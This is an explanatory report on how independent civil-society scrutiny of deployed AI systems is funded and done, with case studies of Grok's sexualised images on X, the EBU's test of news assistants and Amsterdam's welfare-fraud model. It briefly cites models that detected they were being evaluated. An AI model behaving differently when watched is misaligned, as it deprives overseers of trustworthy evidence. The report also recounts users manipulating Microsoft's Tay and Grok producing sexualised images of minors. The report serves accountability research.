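# How independent scrutiny of deployed AI systems is funded and sustained

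## What is civil-society scrutiny of deployed AI, and what does it depend on?

Civil-society scrutiny of deployed AI is the investigation of AI systems that the public, businesses or governments already use. It is done by journalists, non-profit organisations and academics who work for neither the company that runs a system nor the regulator that oversees it. Deployed systems include chatbots with millions of users and the software that the Dutch tax authorities used to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. Amnesty International showed in 2021 that racial profiling was part of the software's design. Civitates, a European fund that pays for this kind of work, retells the case in *Bridging the Tech Funding Gap*.

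Companies often release a product to a small group first, so the point at which it counts as deployed is partly a matter of convention. A report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), counts a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation", which would include a limited public trial.

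### What testing before release misses

AI companies test their models before release and catch many problems, but even careful testing leaves gaps. Rao and colleagues point out that a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a test can miss a rare fault by chance. If a model gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 replies to some question, a test of 300 attempts has about a 3% chance of catching the fault. A service that handles a million such questions a day would produce about a hundred dangerous replies daily. Rao and colleagues also cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it appears.

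Users' behaviour is harder to simulate than their questions. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, and that unintended uses appear after release. Its example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist messages.

The product itself also changes. A company may replace the model behind a chatbot, add an image generator, or build the chatbot into a search engine, where it reads pages written by strangers, or a social network, where other users can see its answers. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that their monitoring could hardly keep up with vendors' new features. Grok, the chatbot and image generator made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available inside the social network X. In 2026 AI Forensics, a European non-profit, showed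 that Grok was generating large numbers of sexualised images of women and minors.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report faults in AI systems, that developers cannot find all the faults by themselves, particularly where people use a system in settings its developers never considered. Outsiders bring knowledge of those settings, and they outnumber the developers.

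### Who does the work

Journalists are good at persuading people to talk and at obtaining documents. In October 2026, the news agency Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models may publish. The report drew on people who knew of the private talks, and questioning a chatbot would not have revealed this. Journalists also find individuals whom a system has harmed, and they reach a large audience. But newsrooms can seldom afford to run the same test every week for a year.

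Non-profits can stay with a subject for a long time. AI Forensics specialises in technical investigations of platforms and AI tools. Reversing.works concentrates on software that manages workers. In 2024 it revealed that the delivery company Glovo was tracking couriers outside their shifts and keeping hidden scores on them. Groups like these also take their evidence to regulators and press for a remedy, which most newspapers will not do.

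Academics are slower, but their strengths are controlled comparisons and procedures that others can repeat. Longpre, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and colleagues elsewhere compared 12 channels for reporting AI faults, field by field, and found that only three let the reporter stay anonymous. They then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and built a common reporting form. One co-author works at Google, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google collaborated on the form. Industry involvement is sensible here because companies must agree to receive the reports, but it means that a university affiliation alone does not place a study outside the industry.

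### How this differs from other oversight

The maker of Quill, a hypothetical chatbot, offers it as an app and has just built it into a search engine. Several parties outside civil society will examine it.

The company's own staff can see the most, because they hold the records of every conversation. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes Clio, a system Anthropic uses to group chat transcripts into clusters of similar conversations, which its model Claude then labels. With a similar tool, Quill's maker could learn what share of its users ask about medication and how they word their questions. The company also decides what to study in the data and whether to share the findings with anyone outside.

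The company may also commission an outside firm to try to break Quill's safeguards, but the company chooses the firm, agrees the scope and usually pays. Some outside examiners are now embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consultancy Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Anthropic conceded in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Companies call these examiners "independent", and they may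 well be candid, but their relationship with the company that hires them differs from the one between Quill's maker and a reporter it has never met.

A regulator has legal powers that none of the others have. It can demand Quill's internal documents, check whether the company assessed the risks that the law names, and impose a fine. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, the European Commission has such powers over the largest platforms and search engines. But a regulator is limited by its statute and the size of its staff, and it needs somebody to notice the problem. Civitates and the European AI & Society Fund argue that Europe's technology laws will fail unless civil society helps to monitor and gather evidence. Both organisations fund that work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The narrower claim that regulators benefit from evidence that others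 collect is hard to dispute.

Civil society would examine Quill from outside the company. A journalist might look for a former employee with a memo about ignored complaints. A non-profit might open ordinary accounts, ask Quill the same 200 election questions every week in six languages, and record each wrong polling date. This is outside testing, which means studying a system only through what any user or paying customer can see and do. An academic might send Quill thousands of paired medical questions that differ only in the apparent sex of the patient, or might ask volunteers for copies of their own chat histories, a method known as data donation. The company could investigate some of these issues faster using its logs, but it might never do so, or might keep the results private.

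### Money, access and independence

All of this work depends on money, access and independence. Money pays for salaries, computing and lawyers. Access is how much investigators can see of the system and how it is used. Independence means they can choose their questions and publish their findings without the consent of the funder or the company. Investigators can often get more of one by giving up some of another.

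Suppose a university team wants to know whether Quill, an AI system, gives worse medical advice to people who write in broken English. Quill's maker offers $200,000 and a sample of real conversations with the names removed, on condition that it may review the paper before publication. A foundation offers the same sum but no data, and asks for no say over the findings. The two grants would fund different studies, and neither study could replace the other. With the company's grant, the team can measure how often real users received bad advice, but the company may ask it to cut a passage it considers confidential. With the foundation's grant, the team can publish whatever it finds, but it has to write the medical questions itself, so it will learn how Quill answers invented patients and have to guess how common such exchanges are in real use.

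Anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what outside evaluators publish in early October 2026, weeks after both had publicly promised to let evaluators work freely. The companies' replies, summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), support part of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it usually removes secret details, does not seek to approve whole reports, and lets evaluators say when the cuts were large. The companies have a reasonable concern, since an evaluator working in their offices could take trade secrets to a rival. But one person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that a judgement of risk may depend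 on information that is also a trade secret.

Similar terms apply to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

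Tobacco and fossil fuel companies, among others, have tried to influence research into their products. *The risks of industry influence in tech research* argues that technology companies are in a stronger position to do this because they control the data and platform access that researchers need, as well as much of the funding. A chemist could buy cigarettes to study, but a researcher who wants to study a million conversations with Quill has to ask Quill's maker for access.

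Investigators report problems with both money and access. *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* presents a 2026 survey of members of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association whose members take no funding from Big Tech. Of the independent AI researchers who responded, 72% named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier, and the Coalition describes money as the pressure they face most consistently. People who have turned down the industry's money will feel its absence more than most, so these findings may not hold for academics in general.

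The terms of a grant matter as well as its size. Project funding pays for a specific piece of work over a fixed period, while core funding can be spent on anything within an organisation's mission, including salaries, rent and legal costs. A non-profit with an 18-month project grant can test Quill's election answers, but the grant will not pay for a second round if the company replaces the model in month 19, and there may be nothing in the budget for replying to a lawyer's letter in month six. Core funding can cover both. It suits this work better because deployed systems keep changing, and Civitates asks the EU for flexible, long-term money for much the same reason. Donors can also contribute to a pooled fund, in which one body awards money on behalf of several of them. This puts some distance between each donor and the investigator, although somebody still chooses who gets the grants.

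Unrestricted funding does not guarantee independence, because the donor may have a stake in the result. Transluce, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, refuses any money that would give a funder editorial control. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, out of their personal holdings. These donations were all unrestricted, but the donors' employers make the systems that Transluce examines. Publishing the percentages lets readers form their own view of Transluce's independence, but does not show whether the donations had any effect.

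### The loss of free research tools

Access used to be easier, at least for social media. Twitter made its application programming interface (API), which lets software request data in bulk, free to the public when it launched in 2006, according to Research Professional News. Researchers used it to track the spread of misinformation and to help respond to natural disasters. In early 2023 the company, by then owned by Elon Musk and later renamed X, announced that it would end free access. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research protested in a letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Twitter API changes set to disrupt public interest research*, that listed projects on wildfires, consumer fraud and child safety among those at risk.

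X went ahead with the new prices, which Research Professional News gives as $100 a month for basic service, $5,000 for professional and $42,000 for enterprise. Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don't forget Elon Musk* (2023) put the cost of access as high as $210,000 a month. The Coalition then surveyed 167 researchers, and the Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter* reports that more than 100 of their projects had been cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms.

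Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on its platforms, on 14 August 2024. Ortutay (2024), in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election*, describes it as widely used by researchers, watchdog organisations and journalists. Meta's closure notice, *CrowdTangle* (2024), directs researchers to a replacement, the Meta Content Library. According to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool*, tens of thousands of people had had access to CrowdTangle, while Meta had reportedly admitted several hundred researchers to the library. Journalists could apply only if they belonged to a non-profit newsroom or had a research institution as a partner. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, calls the result a "post-API" environment, in which the demand for independent evidence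 has outgrown the means of producing it.

Researchers never had an equivalent of the once-free Twitter API for studying chatbots. The Twitter API made it quick to collect data that was mostly already public, whereas a chatbot conversation is usually visible only to the user and the company. Grok is a partial exception, since it replies in public when users of X call on it in a thread. AI companies do sell APIs, but these return only the model's answers to the customer's own prompts, not what other people asked. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes data on where companies have integrated a model, data on how people use the resulting applications, and reports of incidents and harm. Outsiders can gather incident reports themselves, but the companies that build and run the products hold most of the other two kinds of data.

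Privacy is a good reason not to publish those records. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and that timestamps and details of a person's activity can identify them even after names are removed. Privacy is a weaker reason to refuse a researcher who would work on the records under supervision, as medical researchers do with patient files. But investigators of chatbots mostly make do with outside testing, donated histories, and whatever companies offer through their own access programmes or must hand over under laws such as the DSA.

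## How are these investigations done, what do they cost, and what have they changed?

Investigators of deployed AI mainly put scripted questions to a chatbot, collect what it posts in public, open test accounts, ask volunteers for their chat histories, or request documents from a public body. None of these methods shows how common a harm is across everyone's private use, because only the companies hold records of all that use.

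### Ways of gathering evidence

Scripted questioning starts with a list of questions, ideally ones that real people ask. The investigators put each question to the chatbot in a fresh conversation, under the same settings, and save the answer with its date and links. Raters then mark the answers against written criteria, preferably without knowing which chatbot produced them. Since every chatbot gets the same questions, the method is good for comparing answers across products, languages or months. AI Forensics' *Annual Report 2024* describes a study of whether chatbots' safeguards on election questions worked consistently across different chatbots, languages, elections and interfaces.

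An error rate measured on a scripted list of questions applies only to that list. If Quill, the hypothetical chatbot, gets 30 of 200 election questions wrong, its error rate on the list is 15%. Users who mostly ask the easy questions will see a lower rate, and users who ask questions that aren't on the list may see a higher one. Asking each question 50 times would show which errors happen only occasionally, but it would not make the list more like real use.

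When a chatbot answers real users in public, investigators can write software that searches the platform for its posts, downloads them and records the requests that prompted them. This method captures requests that researchers would not have thought of, but it misses private use and anything the platform deleted before the software ran.

Test accounts let investigators change one thing about the user. A team could register one Quill account to a 13-year-old and another to a 40-year-old, ask both for help with an extreme diet, and compare the answers. With enough pairs of accounts, the team can separate the effect of the stated age from the ordinary variation between replies. But an adult writes the teenager's messages and has to guess how a teenager would type. A company's terms of service may also forbid such accounts.

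Data donation is the only one of these methods that gives researchers access to private conversations with a chatbot. Volunteers download their histories from the company, delete anything they want to keep private, and send the rest to the researchers, who remove names before analysing it. But volunteers are not typical users. If people who have talked to Quill about suicide are half as likely to donate as everyone else, the donated histories will show only about half the true share of such users. Researchers can ask volunteers their age and sex and correct for those, but it is much harder to correct for people's reluctance to share embarrassing conversations.

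Document requests work on governments because freedom-of-information laws let people ask a public body for the code, manuals, contracts and internal tests behind a system it uses. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, investigated the model that Rotterdam used to rank welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. Lighthouse Reports (2023) lists the model's 315 inputs, which included age, language skills and caseworkers' subjective judgements. Nobody could have identified these inputs by watching whom the city investigated. However, documents can be out of date, and they may describe the system that officials meant to run instead of the one they ran.

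The requests can also take a long time. Amnesty International's research into Denmark's welfare algorithms ran from May 2022 to April 2024, according to an account published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. NNIT, a company involved in the Danish system, declined to explain its contracts, citing confidentiality.

### Grok's images on X

In late December 2025, many users of X were publicly asking Grok to undress people in photographs. To measure this for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, collected about 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and about 20,000 images that Grok had generated for some 8,500 users. Both sets dated from 25 December to 1 January, and Bouchaud collected them on 2 January without filtering by content.

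A language model classified at least a quarter of the posts as requests for images. AI Forensics' later policy brief describes all 50,000 as prompts for image generation, which is more than the original analysis supports.

A second model, Google's Gemini, classified each image by whether it showed a person, how old the person looked and what they were wearing. It labeled 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got matching percentages. A sample of 100 can confirm a figure near 50% only to within about ten percentage points, but an error that large would not have changed the overall finding.

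Gemini classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing somebody who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30, or 0.15% of the sample, that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young children. Grok should never have made these images, and AI Forensics found them in a partial collection covering eight days.

The study measured clothing but could not determine consent, so some of the 53% may have shown people who had asked for the picture. Bouchaud also acknowledges that the sample was incomplete, so the shares apply only to the collected images and can't be used to estimate a total for X.

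The resources were modest. Bouchaud is the only researcher named in the credits, and AI Forensics published the results on 5 January, three days after the collection. The organisation did not need to apply for a grant first, because core grants from three foundations already paid for its work.

Several governments acted before the study appeared, so it cannot have caused those actions. Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that India gave X a 72-hour ultimatum on 2 January and that Malaysia's communications regulator announced an investigation on 3 January. French ministers had already alerted prosecutors in Paris, who widened an existing investigation of X.

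AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) includes a timeline of further events over the next ten days. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep preserving its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's attorney general opened another investigation on 14 January. On 15 January X announced it had taken measures to stop Grok from creating intimate images of people.

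AI Forensics measured again on 13 and 14 January and found minimal attire in fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X, down from about half. It took this as a sign that X had added safeguards. Some of the fall may have come from the subscription rule, which changed who was requesting images. Verified users made 22% of the images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards, and paying users may want different pictures. The first sample included roughly 4,400 images by verified users, so comparing only verified users' images from before and after would show how much of the fall came from the change of users.

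The follow-up also shows how little can be learned about private use from public posts. Grok's separate website and app could still produce far more explicit material than Grok on X. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, though this sample can't be used to estimate what share of all Grok conversations are sexual. AI Forensics passed images of suspected minors to French regulators and to a French organisation that handles reports of child abuse material.

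### News answers from four assistants

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest studies to use scripted questioning. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

The team chose 30 questions from searches that audiences had made, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?" The broadcasters translated them where necessary and put them to the free version of each assistant between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The Finnish broadcaster tested in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of 30 questions for four assistants, or 2,760 possible answers. Refusals, failures and absences reduced this to 2,709 answers, which 271 journalists rated without knowing which assistant had written them. They marked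 each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and any slant the assistant had added to the broadcaster's reporting.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. Some cited a page that did not support them, and others cited nothing. Significant inaccuracies affected 20%. Three assistants in the Netherlands and Finland named Francis as the current pope weeks after he died, and one of them gave the date of his death in the same answer.

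Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall rate falls from 45% to about 34%. All four had accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22% of answers.

Parts of the design may have made the assistants look better or worse than they do in ordinary use. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users do and which may have led to more bad citations. But broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their sites lifted the blocks during the test, so the assistants had better material than usual. The team also had to fix its questions well in advance, which left out most fast-moving stories, a kind the EBU acknowledges assistants struggle with.

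The broadcasters also have a stake in the outcome, since they compete with AI assistants for audiences. Hiding the assistants' names stopped the journalists from favouring one product, but they still knew they were marking AI answers. Project teams then checked whether the evidence supported each problem marked as significant, which guards better against exaggerated problems than missed ones. Nobody marked news articles by journalists in the same way, so there is no human result to compare with the headline figures.

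To see whether the assistants had improved, the BBC compared 237 answers from the new round with 362 from a similar test it had run on its own in December 2024. The share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. A drop of that size is unlikely to be chance, but the test conditions had changed too. The first round used paid versions of three of the four products, which should have made it easier for them, and probably contained more breaking news, which should have made it harder.

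There is little evidence of any effect on the companies. The broadcasters published a guide for AI developers along with the study, and EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) announced that they were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws and that they wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis. ChatGPT's free version had already moved to a newer model by the time the results came out in October.

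In July 2026 the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies at a United Nations side event. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure, although the answers behind it were by then more than a year old. A month later, Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) reported on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and they did better than search engines. Debunking propaganda is a different task from citing a broadcaster correctly, so the test does not overturn the EBU's findings, but the 45% figure is weak evidence of how today's assistants perform.

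### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports asked the city of Amsterdam for its records on Smart Check, a model the city was building to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get such material elsewhere, but Amsterdam handed it over immediately. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes the city's openness to its confidence that it had built a fair system.

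Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and sent those that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The investigator could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, so being flagged by mistake was a burden even for applicants who eventually got the money.

To find out whom the model treated unfairly, Lighthouse needed its results for real applicants as well as its code, but European data protection law stopped the city from sharing those results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the two sides worked around this. Lighthouse wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real records, and the city sent back only the total number of people in each group whom the model had flagged rightly, flagged wrongly, or passed over. The testing took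 eight months. MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw joined the investigation and published with Lighthouse in June 2025.

The totals show why the question "is it biased?" had no single answer. Before any correction, the model produced these results for every 100 applicants in each group:

| | Without Dutch citizenship | With Dutch citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 53.0 | 34.6 |
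| Flagged wrongly | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33% | 40% |

An applicant without Dutch citizenship was about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than a Dutch citizen, but a flag on a Dutch citizen was more likely to be wrong. Both are reasonable measures of fairness, and they gave opposite results because the two groups differed in how often their applications warranted investigation. When groups differ in this way, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. Amsterdam chose to equalise the measure in the middle row of the table, on the grounds that each group should bear the same burden of needless investigations.

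The city then retrained the model, giving some past cases more weight and others less, and the gap almost disappeared in testing. In the summer of 2023 it tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias reversed, with Dutch citizens now more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed attention.

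Amsterdam's own monitoring worked as intended, and the city ended the pilot in November 2023, a year and a half before the investigators published. (The Lighthouse summary gives autumn 2024, but its methodology and MIT Technology Review's article give the earlier date.) The article, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), quotes the responsible city official as saying that a model with enormous bias would have been very hard to justify.

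The outsiders found that applicants with children were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction for nationality had widened that gap. A spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis had never covered whether applicants had children.

The arrangement required trust, since the city could have sent back false numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign of that, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier analysis, and some figures for the corrected model differed from those it had published. The investigators still learned the error rates for each group across a whole system in real use, without seeing anyone's file. Outside testing of a chatbot cannot provide that information. Quill's maker could run an outsider's tests on its logs in much the same way.

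### What an investigation costs

The simplest way to estimate the cost of an investigation by AI Forensics would be to divide its yearly spending by the number of investigations it publishes, but its 2024 report gives neither a headcount nor a total budget, only that the budget grew by nearly 50% in a year. The report describes seven published studies, some of them done with partners. Every €1 million of spending would therefore come to about €143,000 per study, though the seven are only the ones AI Forensics chose to feature.

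Lighthouse publishes full accounts. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026), it spent €2,435,769 that year on all its journalism, of which AI is one subject among several. For scale, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin non-profit that also investigates algorithms, reports €1.93 million in grants for 2025. Lighthouse's money went on the following:

| Item | 2025 spending | Share |
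|---|---|---|
| Core team | €1,714,809 | 70.4% |
| Travel | €238,281 | 9.8% |
| Freelancers | €208,726 | 8.6% |
| Office and phones | €68,751 | 2.8% |
| Software, subscriptions and hosting | €38,740 | 1.6% |
| Insurance | €20,018 | 0.8% |
| Accountancy and audit | €17,022 | 0.7% |
| Everything else | €129,422 | 5.3% |

Lighthouse does not state how many investigations this paid for, but its core team had 31 people. That comes to about €78,600 per person per year, or €6,500 a month, including rent and travel. Only five of the 31 were full-time employees, so the cost of a full-time person would be higher if some of the others worked part-time.

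This rate gives a rough estimate for the Amsterdam investigation. One person working full-time for the eight months of testing would have cost about €52,000, and three about €157,000. These staffing numbers are guesses, and the estimate leaves out months of interviews, the time of the two partner newsrooms, and the hours that city officials spent running tests. Amsterdam estimated that Smart Check had cost it about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

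Two people working on the Grok study for a week would have cost about €3,000 at Lighthouse's rate, which is very little by comparison. AI Forensics could work that fast only because it already had trained staff and working collection software. In *Digital detectives*, a profile by the EU's Next Generation Internet programme, a team member explains that the software can break whenever YouTube, TikTok or Microsoft Copilot changes its interface. AI Forensics has to keep repairing it even when there is no scandal to investigate. A funder who paid only for the week in January would not be covering the years of work that made the study possible.

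Staff time is also the largest cost of scripted questioning, although it is hard to see in the broadcasters' study because the journalists were already on the payroll. They rated 3,062 answers. If each took half an hour, the rating took about 1,500 hours, which would cost about €60,000 at Lighthouse's rate, not including time spent translating questions and checking ratings.

Regular monitoring costs more. A non-profit that asked Quill 200 election questions a week in six languages would collect 62,400 answers a year. Checking them at five minutes each would take three people working full-time and cost roughly €240,000. An AI model can do most of the checking, as one did for Grok's images, but a person still has to review its work.

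Other costs depend on the method. Testers may have to pay for subscriptions, phone numbers for test accounts, and usage fees for sending questions in bulk. Collecting images or chat histories requires secure storage, especially if the material may be illegal or contain private details. Lawyers may need to review both the method and the draft, but Lighthouse's accounts don't list legal fees separately. Marc Faddoul, the director of AI Forensics, told Ströbele Romero in *AI Forensics vs. BigTech* that his organisation bears all the legal risk. The estimates above exclude the cost of lawsuits and of investigations that found nothing and were never published.

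### Whether publication changes anything

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of such work is *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019). It followed up on *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. Their paper named the companies and reported that all three products did far worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. For the 2019 study, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the three companies' updated products and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

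All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Megvii, and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon's error rate was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, close to the named companies' original rates.

This is good evidence that being named made a difference. If the whole industry had been getting better, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. But Raji and Buolamwini measured those two only once, so they could not tell whether either had also improved from an even worse start. The named companies were also not chosen at random. And because both rounds used the same photographs, a company could have tuned its product to faces like those in the test without improving it as much for everybody else.

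A stricter study would test all five companies' products, publicly name some of the companies at random, and then test all five again with new photographs. Investigators would have to keep quiet about faults they found in the other companies' products, which few would accept.

The recent cases support weaker conclusions. The broadcasters named all four assistants, so they had no unnamed product for comparison, and the improvement the BBC found could have come from newer models. Comparing Grok with other image generators over the same weeks could show whether the fall was limited to X, but not whether it was due to AI Forensics' figures or to an Indian ultimatum, a French criminal investigation and two national blocks. The figures gave officials and reporters a measure of the problem's scale, and Chan reported them the day after publication. They plausibly had some influence, but how much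 is unknown.

Investigators tend to claim a larger impact for their own work. AI Forensics' 2024 report credits the organization's scrutiny with prompting new safety measures that sent chatbot users to official sources for election information, and calls another of the organization's studies a catalyst for the European Commission's formal investigation of Meta. Both claims may well be true, but the report offers no evidence of what would have happened without this work.

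Partners can be just as generous in crediting investigations with change. MIT Technology Review's article says Lighthouse's 2023 investigation eventually forced Rotterdam to suspend its fraud model. But according to Lighthouse's own account, officials used the model to rank recipients between 2017 and 2021. If they stopped in 2021, the 2023 story cannot have been the reason, although reporters' earlier questions might have been.

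Official files can provide firmer evidence. Faddoul told Ströbele Romero that AI Forensics supplied evidence for the Commission's case against X, which ended in a fine, and that the organisation was named in the investigation file. This shows that its work became part of the case. Only the Commission could say whether it would have fined X without that work.

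## Which foundations and companies fund this work, and on what terms?

Foundations and AI companies have announced large sums for work on AI and society, but little of this money pays for investigations of systems already in use. More of it goes to policy work, public education, the arts, or helping charities use AI. Investigators mostly rely on a few pooled funds, grants for journalists, and individual foundations that give core funding.

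### Humanity AI's $500 million

In October 2025 ten American foundations launched Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. The ten are Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar, Packard and Siegel.

Only part of the $500 million is pooled. According to the MacArthur Foundation's launch announcement, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a non-profit that administers grants for other donors, manages the pooled fund, and each foundation also makes "aligned" grants from its own budget. Neither that announcement nor the later ones by Ford, Mellon and Humanity AI include the amount for each type of grant. By autumn 2026 the pooled fund had committed $18 million, or 3.6% of the total. At $18 million a year, it would commit $90 million in five years, and the foundations would spend the remaining $410 million, about four-fifths of the total, themselves.

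The MacArthur Foundation's *10 million to advance AI by and for people* lists eight aligned grants that total the full $10 million. If each foundation decides which of its grants count as aligned, some of the $500 million may be money the foundations would have spent anyway.

Accounts of the first pooled grants, from May 2026, differ on the sum and the number of grantees. The MacArthur Foundation announced "$18 million in new grants", but Humanity AI had awarded only $8 million and was keeping $10 million for a later open call. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports 12 grantees. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) gives no total and names only nine organisations that received $500,000.

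Ford lists ten organisations receiving $500,000 each, including the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, which Mellon leaves out. The remaining $3 million goes to AI Civics, a project that the research institute Data & Society leads with the Digital Public Library of America. Counting both AI Civics partners, the total is 12 organisations.

Ford describes each grant in a sentence, which allows a rough grouping by purpose:

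| Main purpose | Grantees | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Community discussion of AI | AI Civics | $3.0m |
| Research and advocacy on AI's harms and on rights | AI Now Institute, Center for Democracy and Technology, Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, Distributed AI Research Institute, TechEquity | $2.5m |
| Policy analysis and forums | Council on Foreign Relations, Partnership on AI | $1.0m |
| Higher education and culture | Student Defense, Kinfolk Tech | $1.0m |
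| Journalism | Pulitzer Center | $0.5m |

Some of the research groups may well examine deployed systems, but only the Pulitzer Center's grant, 6% of the money, is clearly for reporting on them. MacArthur's own list of grants is similar. The foundation gives $1 million to the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, which supports journalists who report on the effects of AI. Most of the other $9 million goes to think tanks and universities, including $2 million for the Brookings Institution and $2 million for a forum at the London School of Economics.

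Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers $10 million in grants of $75,000 to $1 million, each lasting up to three years. That could fund between 10 and 133 projects, depending on grant size. Humanity AI announced the call on 10 September and closed it on 21 October. It plans to pay each grant at the start where it can, which helps small organisations that could not cover salaries while waiting for an instalment.

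The call is open to work in the United States, and the lead applicant must be a tax-exempt American charity. Audits and evaluations of AI systems are eligible, but projects that are mainly research are not. The affected community must lead the work, and it must concern education, labour and the economy, or the humanities, arts and culture. Democracy and security, two of Humanity AI's five original priorities, are not on the list.

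Warehouse workers could therefore apply for money to audit the software that sets their shifts, but a university team testing Quill's election answers would struggle to qualify, however good its method.

### Pooled funds in Europe

The European AI & Society Fund is smaller but supports investigation more directly. It collects money from foundations and other donors and awards it to public-interest groups across Europe. The Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that 18 partners provided €10 million in 18 months, and that the Fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020. Some of the partners are American, including the Hewlett Foundation.

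The European AI & Society Fund distributed €2.4 million of new money in two rounds in 2025, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*. In one round, ten organisations shared €400,000 for work on how governments put the EU's AI Act into practice, an average of €40,000 each. In the other, 15 projects shared €2 million for holding people who misuse AI to account, an average of about €133,000 each.

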